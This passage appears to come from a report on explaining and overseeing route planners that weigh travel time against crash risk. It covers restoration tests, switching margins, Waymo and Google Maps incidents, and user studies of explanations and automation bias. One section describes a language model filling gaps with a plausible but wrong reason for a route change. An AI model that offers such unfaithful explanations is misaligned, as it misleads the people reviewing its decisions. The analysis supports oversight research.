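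The arrival time also makes a close decision look easy. After the real delay, the app could truthfully announce that A is 13 minutes faster than C. But the planner's scores put A ahead by only 1 point, because the added risk cancels out 12 of the 13 minutes. A reviewer who knew the two routes were almost tied might well stay on C.

Displaying the risk of both routes would show that the new one is more dangerous, but not why the planner switched. If a hazard report had been lost, the risk figure would also be wrong.

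### Finding the cause by restoring inputs

An investigator can often find the cause of a switch by restoring old inputs and rerunning the planner. This requires a saved copy of everything the planner used before and after the switch, including the travel times, hazard data, map, weight, risk limit and software version.

1. Run the planner with all the old inputs, then with all the new ones. It should choose C the first time and A the second. If it doesn't, the records are incomplete or the planner makes some choices at random.
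2. Starting from the new inputs, restore one old value and run the planner again. Put the new value back before testing the next input.
3. Note every input whose restoration brings back C. The switch depended on each of them.
4. If no single restoration brings back C, restore the inputs in pairs, and then in larger groups if necessary.
5. Find out whether each responsible input was correct, and who or what changed it.

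Testing every changed input is important, even after one of them makes the planner choose C again. In two of the switches in the table, both the delay on C and the weight changed.

| Input restored | 3-minute delay, weight cut from 2 to 1.6 | 1.5-minute delay, weight cut from 2 to 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | A (42.8 against 46.2) | A (44.4 against 45.1) |
| Delay only | A (42.8 against 43.2) | C (43.6 against 44.4) |
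| Weight only | A (46 against 47) | C (45.5 against 46) |
| Both | C (44 against 46) | C (44 against 46) |

With the 3-minute delay, either change was enough to cause the switch. Undoing one left the other to cause it, so an investigator who undid them only one at a time might conclude that neither mattered. With the 1.5-minute delay, the switch required both changes. An investigator who undid the delay, saw the planner return to C and stopped there would blame the traffic and miss the change in weight.

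Investigators also need to vary two inputs together when testing for a relaxed risk limit. In the example with the fallen tree, restoring the ceiling of 5 while C is closed produces no route, which is a strong clue that the software raised the ceiling to get one. Reopening C but leaving the ceiling at 10 still produces A. The planner returns to C only when the investigator both reopens C and restores the ceiling of 5.

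Testing 20 changed inputs singly and in pairs takes 210 runs, or a few seconds for a planner that finds a route in milliseconds. But one traffic update can change thousands of travel times at once, and testing every pair would take millions of runs. It is quicker to restore all the traffic data together, then all the hazard data, and so on. If one link is responsible, the investigator can find it among 1,000 in about 10 runs by repeatedly restoring half of the remaining links.

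The procedure shows which input changed the choice, but not whether that input was correct. If the planner chooses C again when C's old travel time is restored, the reported delay caused the switch, but somebody still has to check that the delay was real. The procedure also doesn't show whether the planner's own cars caused the delay. To find out, the operator has to estimate what traffic on C would have been without those cars, probably with a simulation.

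### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a *switching margin*, the minimum gain a new route must offer before the planner leaves the current one. If A has to beat C by more than 2 points, the delay on C that triggers a switch rises from 2 minutes to 4, and the van no longer causes one. The drawback is that the planner sometimes stays on a route that scores worse than another, though never by more than 2 points.

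The margin has to apply to the whole score. A planner that required a 10-minute saving in travel time would still switch, because A is 13 minutes faster than the delayed C. Tesla's minimum-savings setting, described earlier, has the same weakness.

A margin can also keep a planner on the dangerous route. Suppose a delivery company makes the same trip every day, and its planner moves the vans to A because of a 5-minute delay on C. When the delay clears, C scores 44 and A scores 46. C is better by 2 points, which doesn't exceed the margin, so the vans stay on A indefinitely. Applying the margin only to switches that raise risk solves this. The vans would then need a gain larger than the margin to leave C, but could return to it as soon as it had the better score.

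A stronger remedy is to hold any switch that raises risk by more than a set amount until a person approves it. The planner would keep the car on C and ask about A. The car keeps moving while the planner waits, and at 60 mph it travels half a mile in 30 seconds, which may take it past the turn. Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. People who are interrupted several times a day will probably start approving switches without looking.

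Holds also depend on accurate risk data. If the planner loses the report of roadworks on A, the hold still works, because A's recorded risk of 6.5 is well above C's 2. But if the software records A's risk as zero, the switch appears to make the trip safer and happens without approval. If C has flooded but its risk figure is an hour old, a hold can even be dangerous, because the car keeps heading toward the water while the planner waits for approval. A sensible design would skip the hold when the current route is closed or has a fresh hazard report.

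Other causes need their own remedies. Hazard reports should expire, though a real hazard then disappears from the map if nobody renews the report. After a closure, software should raise a risk limit no further than necessary, tell the reviewer, and restore the old limit once a route meets it. A planner can avoid creating congestion by dividing its cars between routes, but some drivers then get a slower or riskier route than others and may reasonably ask for an explanation.

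Operators can catch many faulty updates before release by replaying past trips through the old and new versions of the planner. If the two versions choose different routes for 3,000 of 100,000 recorded trips, engineers can sort those 3,000 by the increase in risk and examine the worst. Replaying trips won't reveal errors that both versions share, such as a failure to flag a dangerous road.

### A muddy detour near Denver

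A switching margin offers little protection when data is missing, as a Google Maps incident in June 2019 shows. A crash had blocked traffic on Peña Boulevard, the main road to Denver's airport, and the app offered drivers a detour. Connie Monsees told the local television station KMGH that it cut her estimated trip from 43 minutes to 23. The detour followed a dirt road that rain had turned to mud. Nearly 100 drivers took it, and cars got stuck and blocked the ones behind them.

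The delay was real, so the app had a good reason to look for another route, but it seems to have had no information about what rain had done to the dirt road. Google responded that problems can arise from unforeseen circumstances such as weather. That is a fair description of a missing input, although rain on an unpaved road is common.

Requiring a detour to save at least 5 or 10 minutes wouldn't have prevented the switch, because this one appeared to save 20. A fixed penalty for unpaved roads, the kind of manual adjustment Google's researchers have described, would have had to exceed 20 minutes, which is far too much on a dry day. The penalty needed to depend on the weather, or the app needed to detect that the first cars on the road had stopped moving.

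Nobody outside Google can run the restoration test on this case because it requires the app's internal records. Missing data is the most likely explanation, but a badly chosen penalty could have produced the same detour.

### Waymo's flooded roads

A robotaxi may drive into danger because the planner sent it toward a hazard, because the car failed to recognize the hazard, or because it recognized the hazard but responded badly. These failures can occur together, and Waymo's recall filings help to distinguish them.

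On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, saying they might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

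The car failed to respond to a hazard it had already detected. The filing doesn't include the planner's reason for choosing that road or whether a drier one was available, so it isn't enough to determine whether the route was also a mistake.

Waymo's first fix, made on the day of the incident, was nevertheless to keep its cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding, using weather-based restrictions and map changes. It was still developing a final remedy when it submitted the filing on 6 May. Restricting routes can quickly contain a fault in the driving software, but only if the company knows where flooding is likely before a car gets there.

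On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell in Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road and stood there for about an hour (Quartz, 2026). Waymo said the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any alert. It told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that such alerts are only one of the inputs it uses to monitor the weather, but the other inputs evidently didn't reveal the flooding in time to keep the car away.

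The missing alert may explain why the planner sent a car down that road, but it can't explain why the car then drove into the water. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper who took another trip that day, said her car got past one pool of water but then didn't slow as much as she expected before hitting a second, according to The Washington Times (2026). That suggests the car failed to recognize or respond to the water, although one passenger's impression of speed is weak evidence.

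Her trip also suggests a problem with replanning. It should have taken 20 minutes but took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times. Each encounter with water gave Waymo hazard data that no weather service could have supplied. If the planner used that data, it still didn't find a dry route, though there may not have been one. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Waymo later said that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were delayed.

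### Closed freeways

Waymo's June 2026 recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents that preceded the recall. In one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

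The Phoenix incidents probably involved both a bad route and a failure of recognition. The closures were planned in advance, so a map with current closure data would have let the planner choose another route before a car reached the ramp. The cars also missed the signs, which were a second chance to avoid the closures. Waymo's remedy addresses both problems by improving recognition of construction zones and changing operations to identify planned closures earlier.

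The Bay Area incidents look more like faults in driving. Waymo attributed them to wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone." Wrong priorities resemble a badly set weight, but here they affected which lane a car took, not which route. The "and/or" leaves open how much each fault contributed. Engineers could separate the two with a version of the restoration test, replaying each event in simulation with the construction zone correctly labeled. If the simulated car still drove between the cones, its priorities were wrong, and if it stayed out, the original car had failed to recognize the zone.

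Waymo began updating its software on 16 June and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June. But on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department noted that the new incidents had happened despite the corrections made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

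The ban protects construction workers, but it also forces every trip onto other roads. If Waymo's cars follow the same pattern as the California crash rates given earlier, moving a trip from a freeway to local streets of the same length could raise its crash risk by about 49%. They may not, since those rates come from all traffic. Crashes at lower speeds also tend to do less harm, and the ban could easily be worthwhile even if crashes increase. But removing a dangerous link from a map always moves traffic to other roads, so the risk on those roads needs to be estimated too.

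### The San Francisco pause

A week after the freeway ban, a storm flooded streets across San Francisco. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had followed the forecast for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road. But at about 10:20 a.m. on 18 November, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service around 11 a.m., and the city's mayor said at least five of its cars had been stranded.

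The car on Oak Street did better than the one in San Antonio in that it stopped before the deep water. But stopping there made the road worse for everyone else, so it was a poor response to a hazard the car had apparently detected. In another case, Infobae reports, Waymo's staff needed half an hour to remotely move a passenger's car from a flooded intersection to the right-hand lane.

One passenger's trip points more clearly to route choice. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, describes a rider who had spent an hour and a half trying to get from North Beach to Mission Bay. His car had pulled over about 10 times when it met flooded streets. Pulling over once is reasonable, but doing it 10 times suggests that the planner kept sending the car toward more water, either because it had no current flood data or because every route was flooded. If every route was flooded,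 the right choice was to end the trip.

Better data from the city could help with the first problem. California's updated rules for driverless cars let local officials restrict access to areas during emergencies by drawing a digital boundary, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. A boundary around the flooded part of Oak Street would remove it from the planner's map without a car having to encounter the water first. Officials would have to draw the boundary quickly and remove it promptly when the street reopened, or it would become another stale warning.

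The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo resumed service the next day but paused it again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storm arrived. Pausing the whole fleet works like a risk limit that no route can meet. It is a sensible choice when the weather changes faster than the planner's hazard data, because it doesn't require knowing which streets will flood. The mayor had asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel, and the pause made little difference to anyone who stayed home. Riders who still had to travel needed another way to do so, and those who drove themselves faced the same flooded streets.

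## Explaining why one route was chosen over another

A *contrastive explanation* gives the reasons for choosing one route over a named alternative. People usually want this kind of explanation even when they don't name the alternative. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of someone asking why a vehicle drove down road A. That person wants to know why it didn't go another way, and the answer may be that the other way would have taken longer.

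Naming the alternative also shortens the answer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a software agent that needs a staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A complete answer to why it picked up its own card has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office. The answer to why it didn't borrow someone else's card has only two: it had its own card, and it ranks using that card above borrowing one. Similarly, a full explanation of why a planner chose route C would cover every road on the map, but an explanation of why it chose C over route A needs only the differences in time and risk.

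Sometimes the person asking for an explanation suggests the alternative route. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation methods for robots, describes adding that suggestion as a constraint and solving the planning problem again. If a driver asks why the planner avoided a certain bridge, the planner can find the best route across it with two ordinary searches, one from the start to the bridge and one from the bridge to the destination. If the driver doesn't name an alternative, the software has to choose one.

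### Choosing the alternative

Sukkerd and colleagues developed a method for this, using the indoor robot described earlier. It has three steps.

1. Calculate the chosen plan's expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the explanation counts places instead, for example two locations where the robot would be "somewhat intrusive".
2. For each objective, look for a Pareto-optimal plan that improves it by at least a set amount. The planner does this by putting a ceiling on that objective and searching again, with most of the weight on the other objectives.
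3. State what each alternative would gain and lose, and that the planner judged the gain not worth the loss. If no plan can improve an objective, state that it is already as good as possible.

With a weight of 2 and no delays, the planner in the three-route example chooses C, which takes 40 minutes and has 2 serious crashes per million trips. No route is safer, so the explanation reports that the risk is already the lowest available. For time, suppose the minimum improvement is 5 minutes. Only A takes 35 minutes or less, and the robot's wording, which is in the first person, would become:

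> Route A would make the trip 10 minutes shorter but add 6 serious crashes per million trips. I didn't choose it because the time saved is not worth the added risk.

With a minimum improvement of 1 minute, B also qualifies, and the search picks it because it is safer than A. The driver would then learn about a route that saves 4 minutes, but not about the one that saves 10. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that a very small minimum can produce alternatives too similar to the chosen plan to be helpful, but they let the designer decide how large it should be.

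The wording doesn't include the weight, but a reviewer can work out limits on it. A planner that rejects A must have a weight of at least 1.67, the value at which A and C tie. When the broken-down van delays C and the planner switches to A, it accepts 6 more crashes per million trips to save 13 minutes, so its weight can't be above 2.17. Explanations from two different days therefore show that the weight is between 1.67 and 2.17, as long as nobody changed it between those days.

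The explanation should include what is lost by choosing the route. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, designed contrastive explanations for a system that steers ships away from collisions. The system compares manoeuvres on seven criteria, and the explanation mentions only the one on which the chosen manoeuvre has the largest advantage over the alternative. This keeps the text short for a busy officer. But if a route planner used the same rule after the van's breakdown, it would explain the switch to A by the 13 minutes saved and leave out the 6 added crashes. That explanation would be accurate, but no more useful than the arrival time alone.

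### Testing whether explanations help

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on 106 online workers, seven of whom they excluded for invalid answers. Each of the remaining 99 received a list of priorities expressed as prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, and judged whether each of three plans for a robot delivering a package was the best available for those prices. The plan was the best in half of the scenarios, and in the others the robot had planned with different, randomly chosen priorities.

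Everyone saw the plan on a map, with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 people in the explanation group also saw one to three alternatives and what each would gain and lose. The other 49 had to look for better plans on the map themselves.

Across the 297 answers, explanations multiplied the odds of being correct by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.03 to 7.12. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Sukkerd and colleagues also write that people with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but that is a different claim and can't be true here, since 3.8 times 68% would be 258%. Their regression coefficients give these approximate probabilities for a typical participant and question:

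| Robot's plan | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the person's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Not the best for them | 44% | 75% |

In the top row, the odds rise by a factor of 3.8, from about 2.1 to 8.1, but the probability rises by a factor of only 1.3. The bottom row matters more for safety because it shows how often people notice that a planner has the wrong priorities. Without an explanation, they noticed 44% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, and were about as confident as when the plan was right. With an explanation, they still missed about a quarter of the bad plans. If the 44% is accurate, the confidence interval for the rate with an explanation runs from 61% to 85%.

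This is good evidence that the explanations helped, but it doesn't show which part of them helped. The explanation group was given the figures for plans that the other group had to find alone. A plain table of alternatives might have worked just as well as sentences saying that one thing was "not worth" another. The participants also had exact prices and could use a calculator, whereas a driver who has never put a price on a crash has no such prices to check a route against.

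### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Boggess, Chen and Feng (2020), in *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*, let users choose which objective and section of the path a robot's explanation should cover, as well as its level of detail and vocabulary. A basic explanation might read "We move north towards the destination", while a personalized one might read "We move up because it leads to the shortest route."

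The 88 participants were more satisfied with the personalized version, and 92% preferred it overall, but they rated their understanding about the same for both. Boggess and colleagues suggest this was because the maps were simple and both versions contained the necessary information. They didn't test what participants had understood, so it is unclear whether personalization helped in ways that users didn't notice, or made them feel better informed than they were.

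When participants compared the two versions map by map, they chose the personalized one only 57% of the time. The gap between 57% and 92% suggests that people liked having a choice more than they liked the sentences it produced. Boggess and colleagues also think a sense of control may have played a part.

The content of the explanations may matter too. If a user asked why the robot moved east, the system answered that this was part of the optimal plan for the shortest route, and that another action couldn't guarantee that. The answer is contrastive in form, but it contains no times or risks, so the user learns that the robot followed its objective but not what it gave up in time or safety by doing so.

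Showing more alternatives doesn't always make people prefer an explanation. Chen and colleagues, whose rescue robot appeared earlier, asked 100 people to compare a plan showing a single route with one showing several acceptable routes. Participants found the version with several routes more informative 71% of the time, but had no significant preference for it overall. In *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust*, Luo, Du and Yang listed every possible next move in a treasure-hunting game with its expected score, grouping moves with identical prospects on one line to keep the list short. Trust in the game's assistant rose over five rounds with the list and stayed about the same without it. The assistant averaged 91% of the best possible score, so the added trust was mostly deserved. The experiment can't show whether the same list would raise trust in a bad assistant.

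Studies from 2026 give more reasons to keep explanations short. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers and trusted the agent more when it gave them. But giving an explanation was not clearly better than giving none, and a full explanation was sometimes worse.

Jose and colleagues showed their system to four experienced ship's officers, who each judged four simulated encounters. The officers found the explanations useful for understanding the system's reasoning, but also reported a higher workload. One paid little attention to the explanation in a simple encounter because the path on the screen was clear enough, while another thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. Four people are enough to find problems with a design but too few to measure its benefits. Every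 officer also had explanations in every encounter, so the study could not compare their decisions with ones made without explanations. Larger experiments are needed to test whether explanations lead reviewers to accept good routes and reject bad ones.

### Explaining what changed

A driver who took C yesterday and finds the car on A today wants to know what changed. Comparing A with C shows the trade-off but leaves out the van. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for answering the driver's question, developed at Google Research and New York University.

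Thousands of roads may be slower than usual at any moment, but few of them affect a given trip. The algorithm looks for a small set of slow roads that is enough to explain the recommended route. If those roads keep their current travel times and every other road returns to its traffic-free time, the recommended route must still be the fastest. In an example from Seattle, the set is a single bridge, and the explanation is "Due to heavy traffic on the Route 520 bridge, take I-90 instead."

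Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so the algorithm solves an easier version in which it can count part of a delay. If it used the planner's scores instead of travel times, it would report that 2 of the van's 3 minutes were enough to make A equal to C. Schild and colleagues tested the algorithm on maps of Washington State and the German state of Baden-Württemberg, with simulated delays along several competing routes. The explanation typically contained about a tenth of the delayed road segments. They didn't test it on drivers, so it is unclear how many road names a person could take in.

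Schild and colleagues expect the method to work for safe routes too. It could then explain why the planner chose C over the fastest route by naming the dangerous stretches of A and B that led it to accept a longer trip. But the published method assumes that changes only make roads slower, whereas a lost hazard report makes a road look better and a new weight affects every road at once. Tracing either cause requires restoring old inputs, as described earlier.

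### When an accurate explanation misleads

An explanation computed from the planner's data has the same gaps as the data. If the planner has lost the report of roadworks on A, the explanation will understate the added risk of choosing A over C, giving 4.5 serious crashes per million trips instead of 6. The error is worse if the software has stored A's risk as zero, because A will then appear both faster and safer than B and C, and the explanation will show no trade-off. Such an explanation would describe the planner's calculation accurately but encourage the driver to accept a dangerous road.

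Drivers given an explanation of the muddy detour near Denver would have learned that it saved 20 minutes, but they probably couldn't have learned about the mud. Likewise, an explanation of Claude's Mars route couldn't have included what the engineers saw in their ground-level photographs.

A planner's model can also leave out options. In one encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four officers in Jose and colleagues' study rejected the system's manoeuvre. They wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break a collision-avoidance rule. The system couldn't negotiate, so none of its comparisons included that option. The simulation also gave the system the other ships' exact positions, so the study can't show how officers would respond to a confident explanation based on a wrong position.

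#### Explanations written by language models

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what determined the choice. Software can do this fairly easily by filling in a fixed template from the planner's calculation. A language model can write more natural text, but it may fill a gap in its information with a plausible reason.

Suppose an update cuts the weight from 2 to 1.6 on a morning when C also has a 30-second delay. The planner switches to A, which scores 42.8 against 43.7 for C. A language model that receives only the two routes and the traffic report might write that the car changed route to avoid the delay. That explanation is plausible but wrong, because the new weight caused the switch. A would still win by 42.8 to 43.2 without the delay, while under the old weight C would win by 44.5 to 46 even with it.

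Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, limit this problem by having a language model identify the type of question, a conventional algorithm compute the answer, and a language model put that answer into words. In their example, a parent asks how to find time to cook dinner. The algorithm finds that cooking conflicts with taking the children to a sports match, and the reply is that they would have to miss the match. The reason therefore comes from the planning problem, not from the language model's guess.

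Errors can still enter when the system interprets the question or words the answer. A driver who asks about B could receive a correct answer about A, or the final wording could turn "6 more crashes per million trips" into "slightly more risk". Fouilhé and colleagues compared their system with fixed templates in a user study of people's impressions and their success at a planning task. Those measures are useful, but they don't show how often the wording departs from the computed answer.

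The same problem affects *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), which describes a robotic guide dog that uses Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain its movements. Its user study varies how much information the model receives, from obstacles alone to obstacles, turns and a longer history, and looks at perceived quality and trust. The model should have to guess less when it has more information, but a person who can't see the path could easily give a high rating to a confident description of an obstacle that isn't there.

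Software can check the numbers and road names in a generated explanation against the planner's records, which would catch a wrong figure but not a wrong cause. Checking for a wrong cause requires the restoration test described earlier, starting with the input given in the explanation.

### A notice for a changed route

When a planner changes a route, a short notice can cover the trade-off and its cause. It should include what changed, the old and new times and risks, the input that caused the change, the age of the hazard data and the best safer alternative. Here is an example for the switch caused by the van, with invented report times.

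| Part of the notice | Text |
|---|---|
| Change | Your route has changed from C to A. |
| Time | A takes 30 minutes. C took 40 minutes before the change and now takes 43. |
| Risk | A has 8 serious crashes per million trips. C has 2, the same as before. |
| Cause | A broken-down van reported at 8:10 has added 3 minutes to C. Without this delay, you would have stayed on C. |
| Hazard data | Last updated 20 minutes ago for A and 5 minutes ago for C. |
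| Safer alternative | Stay on C. This takes 13 minutes longer than A, with 6 fewer serious crashes per million trips. |

A real notice would use road names instead of letters. *When Shortest Isn't Safest* also recommends landmarks, which older pedestrians can picture more easily than distances and directions.

The notice gives both of C's travel times because the driver expected to arrive in 40 minutes, but the choice is now between 30 and 43. It states the risk of both routes in the same unit. "Four times the risk" would also be true, but it could make a difference of 6 in a million sound much larger than it is. If the risk figure for a road is only an average for similar roads, as it was for most of the Ohio network, the notice should say so.

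The obvious rule for choosing the safer alternative is to take the route with the best score among those safer than the new route. After the delay, B and C tie at 47 points, so the software also needs a way to break ties. C is the better choice here because it is safer than B and the car is already on it. If no safer route exists, the driver should be told so in the notice, since a blank line could look like a fault.

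The cause of the switch and the age of the data are the parts of a notice most likely to reveal a mistake. A driver who saw only an arrival time could not distinguish the five switches from C to A described earlier, but their notices would differ.

| Cause of the switch | What the notice would show |
|---|---|
| Real delay | A van has added 3 minutes to C. |
| Lower weight | A software update lowered the weight on crashes from 2 to 1.6. No road has changed. |
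| Lost hazard report | A no longer has a roadworks report. Its hazard data is 9 hours old. |
| Old warning | C has a roadworks warning, last confirmed 9 days ago. |
| Relaxed limit | C is closed. No other route meets the risk ceiling of 5, so the software raised it to 10. |

In the case of the lost report, the cause alone would suggest that the crew had finished work on A. Only the age of the data shows that the planner may have stopped receiving reports. The software therefore has to record when it last received data from the source, as well as when it last recalculated the route. It also has to distinguish a road that was recently checked and found free of hazards from one that nobody has checked. The age applies to reports of current hazards, since the crash records behind the 8 and the 2 may cover ten years or more.

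With the relaxed limit, the most useful line of the explanation would be the one that names the safer alternative. It would name route B, so the reviewer could see that the software had raised the limit more than necessary.

The full notice suits a dispatcher at a desk or a driver who hasn't set off. It is too long for someone driving at 60 mph, who may have only a few seconds before the turn. The car could instead announce that route A is 13 minutes faster than route C but has 6 more serious crashes per million trips, offer to stay on C, and give the rest on request.

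## How people respond to a recommended route

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, such as a bad route, despite available evidence that it is wrong. The drivers who followed Google's detour near Denver made a bad choice, but not necessarily because of automation bias, since most of them probably saw no sign of mud until they reached it. To measure automation bias, researchers have to give people evidence that a recommendation is wrong and count how often they accept it anyway.

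### Rerouting a convoy with RoboLeader

The US Army's experiments with RoboLeader, the software agent that proposed detours for a convoy, took this approach. In the first experiment, Wright and colleagues recruited 60 people, with an average age of 21, through a Florida university. Each guided a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone through a simulated city on three missions of about 30 minutes. Icons on a map marked possible dangers on the planned route, such as a roadside bomb or dense fog. Text messages from a commander then confirmed the danger or reported that it had cleared.

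RoboLeader suggested a detour whenever the convoy approached a marked area. Each participant received 18 suggestions over the three missions, and 6 of them were wrong. The commander's messages contained enough information to identify the wrong ones, but participants also had to watch camera feeds for hostile figures, answer the commander's questions and ignore messages meant for other units. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds. The simulation paused once a participant acknowledged a suggestion, so nobody had to choose a route while the convoy was moving.

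The participants were split into three groups of 20, which differed only in the wording of RoboLeader's suggestions. One group saw only a recommendation to change route. Another also saw the reason, such as a potential bomb. The third saw both, plus the number of hours since RoboLeader had received the report.

| First experiment, group averages | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
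| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Good suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust score, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

People accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions when no reason was given, but about one in five when one was. They were still willing to accept good suggestions that came with a reason. Adding the age of the report undid about 70% of the reduction in wrong acceptances. Both differences are statistically significant, but groups of 20 give only rough estimates. The 95% confidence intervals for wrong acceptances are 2.2 to 4.3 without a reason and 0.5 to 1.7 with one.

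Participants also differed widely. Eight accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight had seen no reasons. Seventeen accepted none, and 15 of them had seen reasons. The results for correct decisions are weaker. The gain from 14.1 to 15.7 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the drop from 15.7 to 14.7 could easily be due to chance. For comparison, a participant who accepted every suggestion would have scored 12.

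Wright and colleagues included the report's age to encourage people to judge its quality, although they had predicted that the extra information might backfire. They think it made the message ambiguous. A participant who read that a bomb report was 4 hours old could not tell whether that was too old to trust. The notice described earlier also gives the age of its hazard data, and this result suggests that the number of hours alone may not help people spot a stale report.

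The group that did best had the lowest trust. Its trust was significantly lower than that of only one other group, which also saw the report's age, so the result doesn't show that reasons reduce trust compared with no explanation. But the group with the highest trust accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the group with the lowest. A company that judged its route planner by users' trust ratings could therefore choose a design that makes users worse at catching the planner's mistakes.

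### The same task with information about the detour

In the first experiment, participants knew nothing about the detour except the researchers' assurance that it was at least as safe as the original route. In the second, 60 new participants saw icons for possible dangers on both routes. When RoboLeader gave reasons, it listed the dangers on each route and how much weight it had given them.

| Second experiment, group averages | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
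|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Good suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Trust score, from 12 to 84 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

None of the differences between these groups was statistically significant. Even people who saw no reasons accepted only one wrong suggestion on average, so showing reasons could not have lowered that number much.

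People given the additional information wrongly accepted fewer of RoboLeader's recommendations, but they also rejected far more of its good ones. Among those who saw no reasons, wrong acceptances were 2.25 lower than in the first experiment and wrong rejections were 2.9 higher. All three groups made fewer correct decisions than their counterparts in the first experiment. Wright (2016) likewise concludes in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* that more information about the surroundings led people to reject more recommendations, whether or not they saw RoboLeader's reasoning.

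The comparison between the experiments is less reliable than the comparisons within each one, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one experiment or the other. The second experiment's task was also harder, because participants had to weigh two sets of dangers and read longer messages. They took about 11 to 12.5 seconds to decide, compared with about 8 in the first. Some of the extra mistakes may therefore come from the harder choice rather than from having more information.

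Together, the experiments suggest that a short reason can greatly reduce how often reviewers wrongly accept a route when they know little about the alternative. When reviewers can already see the dangers on both routes, a reason may add little, and the main problem may be that they reject good advice.

It is unclear how well this applies outside the laboratory. The participants received course credit or $15 an hour, and a wrong turn couldn't hurt anyone. Sessions lasted about three and a half hours including training, and the researchers dismissed five people across the two experiments for falling asleep. Soldiers in a real convoy would have more training and much more at stake. They would also be under more pressure and couldn't pause the drive while they decided.

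RoboLeader was also wrong a third of the time, which gave people good reason to check it. A commercial route planner should be wrong much less often, so its mistakes may be harder to catch. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023) in which people rejected wrong advice less often when the software was more reliable. Showing them more of the software's reasoning didn't solve the problem.

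### Airline pilots and storms

Pilots have much more practice than students at choosing a route around danger. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues tested 30 airline pilots who averaged 9,300 flying hours. Each pilot rerouted four flights around bad weather using one of three versions of a program called the Flight Planning Testbed. The versions offered different amounts of help, and ten pilots used each one.

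With the *sketching only* version, pilots drew a route by clicking on points on a weather map, and the program calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The *route on request* version also let pilots set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route that met them. The *automatic* version had both tools and also recommended a route as soon as it detected a problem. This route avoided all the turbulence and precipitation in the forecast.

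The hardest flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Some storms in the way reached 43,000 feet, and the plane could not climb above 33,000. The automatic version recommended an eastern route that passed between two severe storms. The program treated the forecast as certain, but storms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two could have closed the gap. Smith and colleagues considered a western route much more reasonable, and chose this flight because the program's recommendation was poor.

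| Version | Pilots who chose the eastern route | Pilots who explored more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Route on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The study's summary highlights that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but this compares four pilots with one. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. The pilots' notes and comments are more informative than the ratio because they show how some pilots reached a bad decision.

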